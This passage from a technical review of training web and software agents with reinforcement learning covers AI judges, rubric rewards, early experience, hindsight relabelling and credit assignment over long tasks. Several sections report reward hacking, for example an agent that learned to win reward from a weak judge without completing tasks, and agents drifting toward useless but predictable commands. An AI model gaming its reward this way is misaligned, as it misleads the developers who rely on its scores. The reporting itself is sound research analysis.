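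They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO four times, changing only the source of the reward:

| Source of reward | Accuracy against human labels | Success on easy tasks after training | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

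The agent trained on GPT-5-mini's verdicts scored 9 points lower than the one trained on rules, although the two rewards differed by only 2.4 points in accuracy. Part of this gap may come from the final grading, which also used rules and so favours the agent trained on them. Among the three agents trained on judge models, which this bias doesn't affect, those with more accurate judges still scored higher.

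GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges but made different errors. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7%, compared with 80.2% for Qwen, and the agent trained on its judgments performed better. This fits Quinn and colleagues' argument, but it is a single comparison based on each agent's best result during training. At the end of training, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks. Wang and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

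With GPT-5-mini as the judge, at least four of the five existing methods misjudged the same 48 attempts. Most were successes that it rejected, often because the proof was on a screen before the last one. With Qwen there were 78 such attempts, and 71 were failures that it accepted. Many of these failed to meet a condition in the task, such as finding the nearest car park. A developer could therefore choose a judge by which type of error does the least harm, although changing the model also changes the number of errors.

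### Judges that look for evidence

Both judges also accepted attempts because the final screen looked right. Better instructions will not correct this if no screenshot shows the fact that matters, so some researchers let the judge collect evidence itself. Wang and colleagues point to two such systems, ProRe and VAGEN, in which the judge interacts with the environment after the attempt. A benchmark called AJ-Bench tests such judges on search, data systems and desktop programs.

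After the guesthouse booking, for example, a judge could look up the arrival date if the site shows it on another page. It would have to look it up before the next attempt changed the booking.

A judge that browses must also avoid changing anything itself. As Quinn and colleagues point out, a developer cannot test an agent on a live system by issuing a refund or placing an order. The judge can safely look up a booking, but it cannot check whether a cancellation link works without cancelling the booking. The judge is also an agent, so it costs money to run and can make mistakes. If it opens last year's booking by accident, its verdict will be wrong.

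### Training on live websites

OpenWebRL is the most complete test so far of whether an AI judge's verdicts are good enough to train agents on real websites. Yang and colleagues, from the University of Illinois and Microsoft, started with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters that reads text and images. At each step, the model received the current screenshot, the web address and the history of its reasoning and actions, then wrote one or more browser commands.

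The first stage was imitation. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, attempted each of many tasks four times, and GPT-4.1 judged which attempts had succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept the shortest successful attempt for each task they selected, which gave them 412 demonstrations on 70 websites.

The agent was trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks, selected from a pool of 292,000 after removing near-duplicates, unstable websites and anything that overlapped with the tests. It made five attempts at each task, each in a separate browser. As is usual with GRPO, every step of an attempt got the same credit, even a wrong click. Models that score single steps, covered in a later section, are meant to avoid this.

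If all five attempts got the same reward, the system discarded the group, which also removed most cases where a website had blocked the agent. The main run covered about 54,000 attempts and took around 300 hours of computing time on Nvidia's B200 chips.

OpenWebRL could not reset the live websites, but this hardly matters for tasks that leave a website unchanged. In DeepShop, one of its three test sets, the agent searches for products, compares them and selects one, and any number of agents can do that at once. The results are much weaker evidence about tasks like booking a room, which change the website.

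Success rates rose at both stages:

| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| The 235B model that gave the demonstrations | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

On all three tests, practice raised the small agent's score above that of the model it had imitated. This is what Silver and Sutton predicted, and it happened on ordinary websites without a perfect checker like Lean. The same training method raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 48.0% to 68.7%, only slightly above the smaller model's score.

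When Yang and colleagues trained the agent to imitate 1,900 less carefully selected demonstrations instead of 412, it started reinforcement learning fairly strong but soon stopped improving and finished below the agent trained on 412. They suspect that heavy imitation makes a model less able to change. Without any imitation, reinforcement learning raised success on the hardest Online-Mind2Web tasks by only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 points after training on the 412 demonstrations.

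They also tried training the agent to copy its own accepted attempts, without making the rejected ones less likely. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web fell below 30%, while training with GRPO raised it above 50%. Both figures come from a stricter setup without the paid browser service used for the main results. Copying may have done worse because it treats a wrongly accepted attempt as a perfect demonstration, but they did not test this.

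The length of attempts mattered too. The final agent trained with a limit of 15 steps and then with a limit of 30. Agents that trained with a single limit did worse:

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| 30 only | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15 only | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 10 only | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |

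Yang and colleagues suggest that shorter attempts make early learning more stable, and that longer attempts later teach the agent to finish longer tasks. Starting with shorter attempts has a clear advantage over training with 30 steps alone only on WebVoyager, where the difference is 7.4 points. On DeepShop, the difference is one task out of 150.

The agent's memory had a larger effect. In training with 15 steps, removing its earlier reasoning from the input lowered its scores by 9 to 24 points, and removing the notes on each action's effects lowered them by 5 to 8 points. Adding a second screenshot made little difference on one test and lowered the scores on the other two.

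### A cheaper judge, and one the agent exploited

A typical training run made 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, at a cost of about $545. To avoid this expense, Yang and colleagues used distillation, training an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce GPT-4.1's explanations and verdicts on 12,500 attempts. On 500 new attempts, the smaller model's verdicts matched GPT-4.1's 89.8% of the time. An agent trained on the smaller model's rewards reached an average of 68.3%, compared with 68.4% with GPT-4.1.

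Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of the same size without this extra training, also served as a judge. The agent's reward during training rose higher than with the other judges, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was much lower. It had learned to get high reward from the judge without completing the tasks. The two 8B judges had such different effects that size alone doesn't determine whether a judge is safe to train against.

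The 89.8% measures agreement with GPT-4.1. Against the human labels in AgentRewardBench, the distilled judge had a precision of 72.8%, so more than a quarter of the attempts it accepted had failed. Yang and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because those trajectories include some actions unfamiliar to the judge and lack the notes it normally receives. A judge that makes many errors may still be good enough if the agent can't learn to exploit most of them.

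Models also assign the test scores. GPT-4o graded WebVoyager and DeepShop, and o4-mini graded Online-Mind2Web using the AgentTrek method. When Xue and colleagues compared graders with human judges, AgentTrek agreed with the humans on only 66.9% of attempts, and WebVoyager's grader on 73.9%. Both graders used GPT-4o for these figures. Using o4-mini improved WebVoyager's grader, so a better model may improve AgentTrek too. The average scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents under the same grader than for estimating how often a user would get the right result.

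The training judge and all the graders were OpenAI models, so a comparison could still mislead if training had taught the agent to write answers that OpenAI's models in general accept even when they are wrong. The failed run with the untuned judge is somewhat reassuring, because the test grader did not reward what the agent had learned in that run. Yang and colleagues also examined 100 failures and traced 9 to a badly defined task or a wrong verdict. Checking 100 graded successes in the same way would be more informative, because any wrongly accepted attempts would be among the successes.

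OpenWebRL's 4B agent beat GPT-5, which averaged 65.8%, and came close to Google's Gemini computer-use preview at 69.3%. Both scores come from earlier papers, where the models ran under different conditions. Much stronger models have come out since, so the result shows how far a small open model can improve, but not how it compares with the best agents in December 2026.

### Grading memos and reports with rubrics

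A shopping task has a right answer, but a legal memo or research report has many acceptable versions, and developers can't judge its quality from a screenshot or a database. They therefore break quality into a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a judge model mark each one as met or unmet.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes the rubric for each question after seeing a reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into four types: essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional matters of style, and common pitfalls. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, a simple way to compute the reward is

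$$r = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining why and 1 for being brief. An answer that briefly explains the danger but never mentions an ambulance gets $4/9$, or 0.44. By the rubric's definition, an answer that misses an essential point is invalid, but if the other answers in the group score 0.3, GRPO will reinforce this one. A developer can prevent this by setting the reward to 0 whenever an answer misses an essential point.

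The method's results appeared at ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed conference, in 2026. Compared with training on a judge's single overall score, the best version improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics has an advantage there. GPQA-Diamond has definite right answers, so the 7% gain is better evidence that the model's reasoning improved.

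Rubrics can also help when a right answer exists. In mathematics, a check of the final answer accepts a correct result even if errors in the reasoning cancel out, but a rubric can penalise those errors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

Much depends on how the criteria are worded. Paper Instruments, a company that trains models for office work, gives an example in *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (October 2026), its report on a model called Ultramarine. A memo has to tell a board which decisions it can make now and which must wait for the lawyers. The report compares three criteria on six sample answers, half of them complete. One criterion requires a particular phrase and order, and two of the three complete answers fail it. Another requires only "a useful forecast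 update for the board", and all six answers pass. The criterion that works specifies which decisions the board can make now and which must wait, but leaves the wording open.

Paper Instruments used artificial tasks and rubrics instead of requests from real users, because users leave too much unstated. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A rubric that assumes revenue would penalise an agent that reasonably ranked the companies by market value. Artificial tasks avoid this ambiguity, but they give the agent no practice at noticing it.

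The company trained Ultramarine from an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The scores are its own:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 Flash | Ultramarine | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI Knowledge Work (internal) | 52.0 | 59.3 | 7.3 |
| JobBench | 56.3 | 62.9 | 6.6 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 4.2 |
| FrontierFinance | 50.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 |
| DiligenceBench | 48.2 | 50.6 | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | 48.8 | 50.2 | 1.4 |

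The average gain is 4.1 points, or 3.4 without the company's internal benchmark, where the gain was largest. On that benchmark, Ultramarine narrowly beat Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19. However, Paper Instruments lists higher scores for newer models, including 65.5 for Claude Fable 5.1. The gains on all six benchmarks suggest that rubric training improves office work to some extent. They are much smaller than OpenWebRL's, but Ultramarine started from a stronger model and the tasks are very different.

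An agent can exploit a rubric in two ways. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measure both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They train a model against one judge, then have a panel of three leading models from different families grade the results. The panel can expose weaknesses specific to the training judge, but not those that all the models share.

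AI judges do seem to share weaknesses. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta AI researchers removed a section from published computer-science papers and compared the original with an AI-written replacement. Judge models preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, and a judge using a standard rubric scored it higher every time. If the originals were better, a model trained on such verdicts would learn to write worse. Meta reports that it can make judges favour the originals and improve a model by training it on their verdicts. However, it collected only 38 human judgments, 18 of them from authors rating sections of their own papers.

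## Learning from consequences without a reward

A judge model reduces everything an agent saw during an attempt to a single verdict. The agent can also learn directly from what it saw, such as error messages, search results and changed prices, even if nobody decides whether the attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues set out a way to do this in an October 2025 paper. They use the term "early experience" for data that an agent generates by its own actions, where the resulting states serve as training targets in place of a reward. They see it as a bridge from human demonstrations to the reward-driven learning that Silver and Sutton forecast.

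### Trying what the expert did not do

The method starts with expert demonstrations, split into pairs of a state $s_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$. At each state, the model proposes $K$ other actions. The researchers carry out each alternative $a_i^j$ from the same state and record the state $s_i^j$ that follows. On WebShop, 1,571 human demonstrations contained 15,464 pairs, and the method expanded these into 122,954 records of an action and its result.

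In one customer-service task, the expert looks up a customer with a tool called `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. The model proposed `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip` and got the response "Unknown action", which the expert's demonstration would never have produced.

One use of these records is to train the model to predict the next state, which Zhang and colleagues call implicit world modelling. The loss is

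$$L_{\text{IWM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

This is the imitation loss with the observed next state in place of the expert's action. The formula does not depend on whether the result was good or bad.

The world model is implicit because the same weights predict states and choose actions, whereas DreamGym uses a separate model to stand in for the website. After one pass through the prediction data, the model trains on the demonstrations with the ordinary imitation loss. Zhang and colleagues used the same total number of updates as for imitation alone, so longer training does not explain the gains. On WebArena, where a page can have hundreds of elements, the model predicts a short summary of the next page instead of its full text.

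The other use is self-reflection. Suppose a WebShop user has a budget of $20. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for $15, and the model's alternative is a red shirt for $30. The model then sees what followed each click and writes a reason for the expert's choice: the red shirt has the right colour but costs too much, while the blue one meets both the style requirement and the budget. If $c_i^j$ is the reason for preferring $a_i$ to $a_i^j$, the loss is

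$$L_{\text{SR}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$$

The model learns to write the reason for the expert's action and then take that action, given only the state. After training, it therefore compares its options before acting, without having to try them.

WebShop's search results already show prices, so the agent did not need to click on the red shirt to learn it was too expensive. An agent learns more from trying an alternative when it can't see the effect beforehand, as with the misnamed tool.

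The reasons can also be weak, because the prompt tells the model which action to justify. In a task about whether aluminium foil conducts electricity, the model wrote that it wasn't sure connecting the battery to a yellow wire was relevant, then concluded that this was the most logical choice. Zhang and colleagues discarded reasons that ended up supporting a different action, but that filter doesn't remove poor arguments for the right action.

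### Results in eight environments

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters in eight environments. Both methods beat imitation alone for every model in every environment. These are the results for the 8B model:

| Environment | Imitation | With prediction | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks in text) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
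| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| SearchQA (research questions, F1 score) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The largest gain came on WebShop, where prediction raised the 3B model from 41.8% to 60.2%. A shop's pages respond to clicks in regular ways that a model can learn. Reflection helped most on TravelPlanner, where an itinerary has to satisfy a budget and several other constraints, and the researchers had only 45 demonstrations.

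The method is still far from solving the problem it was designed for. On WebArena-Lite, the most realistic website test of the eight, it raised the agent's success rate from 4.9% to 8.5%, or from 8 to 14 of the 165 tasks. A gap of six tasks could be partly chance, but the other models improved too. A 70B model, in which the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, scored 13.3% with imitation, 16.4% with prediction and 15.2% with reflection.

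The methods also helped on tasks unlike those in training. On ALFWorld's out-of-domain test, prediction raised the 8B model from 63.3% to 78.1%, a much larger gain than on familiar tasks. On versions of BFCLv3 with missing tools, missing details or very long inputs, reflection raised the 3B model from 5.3% to 13.8%, but raised the 8B model only from 6.7% to 8.0%.

Early experience also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. With an eighth of the WebShop demonstrations, or about 200, it did better than imitation with all of them. On ALFWorld, it did so with half. Prediction kept improving as the model tried more alternatives at each state. Reflection worked best with two to four alternatives, partly because a longer list is more likely to include another good action, which the model then has to argue against.

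WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA have reliable rewards, so Zhang and colleagues could continue training there with GRPO. The 3B model's success rates on WebShop were:

| Training before GRPO | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Imitation | 41.8% | 82.0% |
| Imitation and reflection | 52.7% | 89.8% |
| Imitation and prediction | 60.2% | 92.2% |

The agents that had learned from early experience stayed ahead, although the lead gained from prediction shrank from 18 points to 10. The reward added 40 points to the score of the agent trained by imitation, more than either method added, so a developer who has a reliable reward should use it. Early experience is a better starting point for that training than imitation alone.

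### Whether the agent learns from the consequences

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these gains came simply from training on more text, whatever it contained. Following an earlier method called STaR, they had the 8B model write reasons for the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or results. Success on WebShop fell to 25.0%, below the 47.3% from plain imitation. They suggest that the reasons contained invented facts, which the model had no observations to correct.

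They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. It used the same alternative actions but ignored their results, treating the expert's action as the better one. Its best score on WebShop before training collapsed was 53.1%, compared with about 58% for both early-experience methods. Both comparisons suggest that observed results matter, though DPO also differs from early experience in other ways.

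A later experiment casts doubt on the prediction half of the method. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a 7B model with GRPO, using a reward for predicting the next observation. In a second run, they rewarded it for matching an observation taken from a different moment in the training data. In a third, they ignored the prediction and gave a reward of 0 or 1 at random. They then tested the model on ALFWorld, with a list of permitted actions at each step:

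| Reward in training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on the wrong observations made the model's predictions much worse, but its actions improved nearly as much as with true observations. Without the list of permitted actions, the model trained on true observations did worst of the three, at 9.0% compared with about 14% for the other two.

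Part of the explanation may be that the untrained model was bad at issuing commands. No action took place on 63% of its steps, often because the command was malformed or impossible. All three kinds of training cut this below 20%, and the model also repeated itself far less. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had less to gain from this kind of improvement, since they also learned to write valid commands from demonstrations. But none of that paper's comparisons used mismatched states, so it is uncertain how much of prediction's benefit comes from knowing the environment better.

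### What the method still needs

A next state shows what happened but not whether it was good. In early experience, that judgment comes from the demonstrations, because both methods assume the expert chose the best action. Some human demonstrations on WebShop contained poor choices, so Zhang and colleagues wrote reflections only for tasks the person could finish in fewer than 15 steps.

The researchers also used rewards to help select the demonstrations. For Tau-Bench, a model attempted each of 495 tasks four times, and the researchers kept only attempts with a reward of 1, which left them with 452 tasks. For WebArena, they kept only successful attempts by leading agents. On a website with no way to check success, a developer would need demonstrations from people trusted to do the task correctly. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes a version of the prediction stage that uses the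 model's own attempts instead of an expert's, but it still needs a score to pick the best of four attempts.

The method also has to return to the same state to try each alternative. Suppose a demonstration has 20 steps and the researchers try five alternatives at each. If they can save and restore the website, this takes 100 actions. If they have to start again and repeat the demonstration up to the right step every time, it takes

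$$5 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 1{,}050$$

On live websites, an agent often can't return to an earlier state, because pages change between visits and it can't undo an order. This is a problem for reflection, which compares the results of different actions from the same starting point. The agent can still learn to predict results, since any action and its result can serve as a training example.

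A learned model could replace some of these trials. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an agent for text games that predicts the result of every candidate action, estimates the value of each predicted state, and carries out only the action with the highest estimate. Its predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that could be inferred from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those in which an action revealed a new object.

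Some consequences never appear in what the model observes. It could predict the guesthouse's thank-you page perfectly and still not learn that it had booked the wrong month.

### Whether an agent can surpass the expert without a reward

Both early-experience methods train the agent to take the expert's action. If the expert always searches inefficiently, the agent learns to do so too, and with reflection it also learns reasons for doing so. The agent could still outperform an expert who makes occasional mistakes, because it would learn what the expert usually does. It might also recover better from mistakes, because it has seen where they lead.

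On WebShop, the 3B agent with prediction reached 60.2%, close to the 59.6% reached by the skilled workers whom Yao and colleagues tested in 2022. The same agent reached 92.2% after GRPO. The comparison is rough because the human and agent tests had different setups, but early experience seems to have brought the agent to about human level, and the reward seems to have taken it well beyond. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the agents performed worse than the demonstrations, which were already optimal.

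To surpass the expert, an agent needs another way to tell good results from bad, though not necessarily a numerical reward. A language model already encodes the fact that "sold out" is a bad result for someone trying to buy a shirt, and several methods use this kind of knowledge.

### Changing the goal to fit the result

Hindsight relabelling needs no expert, because it changes the task to match what the agent did. The agent in the first section was asked for a large red shirt and bought a medium. Every click would have been right if the instruction had been to buy a medium red shirt, so a developer can rewrite the instruction and train on the attempt as a success.

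*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains the general form. An agent pursues goal $g$, and the developer later replaces it with goal $g'$ and recomputes the reward for each step:

$$(g, s_t, a_t, r_t) \;\rightarrow\; \big(g', s_t, a_t, R(s_{t+1}, g')\big)$$

This is valid because the goal affects what the agent chooses but not how the environment responds. The best-known version, Hindsight Experience Replay, dates from 2017. It assumes that an agent either achieves a goal or does not, and that a function can map any state to the goal it achieves.

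For language agents, another model can do this job. In *AgentHER* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reads a summary of what the agent achieved and writes a plausible user request that the attempt would fulfil perfectly. A second model then checks every detail of the new request against the record. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reports that about half of failed attempts passed after relabelling. Its system writes lessons from each attempt, and relabelling turned a warning that an approach does not work into advice on when to use it.

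Relabelling can also help with a task the agent has never completed. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robots, training them on what their failed attempts accomplished so that they can use those skills in the original task.

Unlike reflection, relabelling needs neither an expert nor a return to an earlier state. But it requires knowing what the agent achieved, which many websites do not show. Given the request for 4 March and the thank-you page from the guesthouse booking, a relabelling model would probably record a successful booking for that date. Prediction is safer here because its target is the page that appeared, rather than an interpretation of it.

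### Learning from error messages

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) also lets a model use feedback to correct itself, in this case while training it to write programs for contest problems. When a program crashes, the environment might report a division by zero on line 73. The model then rereads its program alongside the error message, and each token's advantage is computed with the same hindsight calculation used earlier for the user's complaint.

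The method can identify the faulty line in a program, while GRPO gives every token the same advantage. With Qwen3-8B, it solved 48.8% of problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. Smaller models benefited less, and a 1.5B model did worse with it than with GRPO, presumably because the model could not identify its mistakes from the messages. The method still depends on tests, both to produce some of the feedback and to identify successful programs, which it shows to the model as examples.

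Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, removed the tests as well. Their method, SELF, uses no demonstrations, rewards or labels of success. The agent attempts a task, and each response from a tool then serves two purposes: the model learns to predict it, and a slowly updated copy of the model uses it to reconsider the action. A 4B model's results on customer-service tasks show why both are needed:

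| Training | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 27.2% |
| Prediction only | 20.1% |
| Hindsight only | 29.4% |
| Both (SELF) | 38.7% |
| GRPO with a reward | 33.3% |

Training on prediction alone made the agent worse. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) reports a similar failure on ALFWorld, where a small model trained first on prediction and then with GRPO reached only 13.2%, far below GRPO alone. That training did not include imitation, which may keep prediction useful in early experience by teaching the model to act on what it has learned.

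SELF beat GRPO without using a reward, which is surprising, and its lead held for an 8B model and in a second environment. But GRPO's gains were modest in these tests, so a better-tuned GRPO run might close the gap. SELF also still relies on judgment, because the model decides in hindsight what it should have done. The model's ability to recognise its mistakes therefore limits what it can learn, much as an expert's taste limits an agent trained on that expert's ratings.

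Prediction can also work alongside a reward. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research developed ECHO, which is unrelated to Tencent's Echo, for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. While GRPO trains the model's commands, an added loss trains it to predict the terminal's output:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.05 \, L_{\text{prediction}}$$

The model therefore learns something even when all 16 attempts at a task fail. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks, a 14B model trained this way succeeded in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 5.2% when trained with GRPO alone. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.05, some agents drifted into commands whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task.

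ECHO also partly replaced demonstrations. On the researchers' own tests, an 8B model trained with ECHO and no demonstrations matched one that had imitated about 15,000 demonstrations before training with GRPO. On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO made up only half of the difference between training with and without demonstrations. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model can learn how a terminal behaves by using one, but that demonstrations still help it decide what to try first.

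Finally, they turned off the reward and continued training the 8B model on prediction alone. Its success rate rose by 10 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 points on a mixed set, after they removed attempts with malformed commands. On a third set, it fell by 3.9 points. They suspect the feedback explains the difference. A failed Python program usually prints an error that identifies the faulty line, while the tasks in the third set often depend on files and settings that the terminal does not display.

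## Why one final reward teaches little about a long task

On WebShop, a reliable reward raised an agent's success rate more than prediction or reflection did, but an attempt there takes only about 5 to 20 steps. Much longer tasks usually end in a single reward too, and the more steps an attempt contains, the harder it is to work out which of them caused the outcome. This is called the credit assignment problem. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that in every area, the final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

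### The same credit for every step

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to book a room on a test copy of a website. Each attempt takes 20 steps, and two succeed. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so GRPO computes these advantages:

$$\text{success: } \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} = 1.73 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} = -0.58$$

Every step of a failed attempt gets −0.58. If the agent did 19 things correctly and typed one wrong date, the update makes all 20 actions less likely.

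Comparing attempts corrects some of this. All eight attempts begin by opening the booking page, so that action receives a total of $2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, which is 0 apart from rounding error. Suppose the agent clicked the date in the calendar in both successes and one failure, and typed it in the other five failures. Clicking then receives a total of +2.89 and typing receives −2.89, as the developer would want.

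But the agent might also have looked at the photographs of the room in both successful attempts and in none of the failed ones. That useless action would then receive +3.46, more than the calendar click. Over many groups such coincidences cancel out, because looking at photographs doesn't make a booking more likely to succeed. Equal credit is therefore roughly right on average, but it takes many attempts for the coincidences to cancel out, and longer tasks contain more of them.

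### Success becomes rare

If each step succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, and one error ruins the attempt, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $p = q^H$. A group of eight teaches GRPO nothing when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, which happens with probability

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

The table uses a success rate of 95% per step. Its last two columns assume that the agent notices and repairs four errors out of five, which lowers the rate of fatal errors from 5% to 1% per step.

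| Steps | Success, no recovery | Groups with no signal | Success, with recovery | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 3% | 82% | 20% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 53% | 61% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% | 37% | 3% |

Without recovery, a developer would need to run about 22 groups of a 100-step task, or 172 attempts, to get one group with any signal. With recovery, the 100-step task is about as easy as a 20-step task is without it. However, recovery also means that more groups of the 20-step task give no signal, because all eight attempts often succeed.

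Length matters mainly because the agent cannot repair every error. It cannot take back a payment or an email, and it cannot fix an error it never sees, such as a date that the website stored in the wrong month. Errors also cluster. An agent that misunderstands a task may get many steps wrong in one attempt and none in the next, so more attempts finish without an error than the formula predicts.

Training can improve an agent's ability to recover from obstacles. Yang and colleagues searched the reasoning of OpenWebRL's agent for signs that it was diagnosing an obstacle, such as a blocked page. The share of steps with such a diagnosis rose from 14.2% to 23.7% during training, even though every step of an attempt received the same credit.

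### How noise grows with the number of steps

Even a group with both successes and failures gives only a rough estimate of how the weights should change. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, prove a limit on how fast the error grows. For one attempt with final reward $r$, the basic policy-gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = r\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_H), \qquad z_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

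where $z_t$ is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The proof assumes that the agent acts with its current policy, that $r$ lies between 0 and 1 however long the task is, and that the average squared length of each $z_t$ is at most some constant $C$.

The probabilities of all possible actions sum to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and $z_t$ averages to zero over the actions the policy might choose. This is true whatever happened earlier in the attempt. When the sum is squared, the products of two different steps therefore average to zero and only the squares remain:

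$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_1 + \dots + z_H\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|z_1\|^2 + \dots + \mathbb{E}\,\|z_H\|^2 \le CH$$

Multiplying by a reward of at most 1 cannot make the estimate longer. Its variance is the average squared length minus the squared length of the true gradient $g$, so

$$\text{Var}(\hat g) \le CH - \|g\|^2 \le CH$$

Averaging over $B$ attempts divides the variance by $B$. If the variance grows as fast as the bound allows, a 100-step task needs 100 times as many attempts as a one-step task to reach the same precision. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, usually reduces the variance, but one number still multiplies all $H$ terms.

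The bound depends on the cancellation between steps and on the limit on the reward. For terms that may be correlated, *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a weaker bound, $H$ times the sum of the separate variances, which grows with $H^2$. If each step can add up to 1 to the reward, the total can reach $H$ and the bound becomes $CH^3$. When there are rewards along the way, a developer can reduce the noise by crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs that the variance of this estimator does not depend on the number of steps. This method does not help when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward comes after every action.

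Noise harms training more when the true gradient is small, so Wei and colleagues measure a noise scale, $\nu = \text{Var}(\hat g) / \|g\|^2$, where the variance is per attempt. They used two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, and gave the reward only at the end. GRPO's noise scale grew roughly in proportion to task length. When they lengthened the tasks 40-fold, from 5 steps to 200, it rose 41-fold for the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold for the runner (from 144 to 4,032).

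If the estimate is right on average, the expected cosine between a batch's gradient and the true one is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. By this formula, 16 attempts at the pendulum task give 0.74 with 5 steps and 0.17 with 200.

The noise scale can also grow much faster than the number of steps when errors compound, because the true gradient then shrinks as the task gets longer. The proportional bound assumes that it does not shrink. In the model without recovery, if training adjusts only $q$, the gradient of the success rate is $Hq^{H-1}$, which falls from 7.5 at 20 steps to 0.62 at 100. The noise scale is $1/p - 1$, which rises from 1.8 to 168, a 94-fold increase for a task five times as long.

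### Is the signal a hundred times worse?

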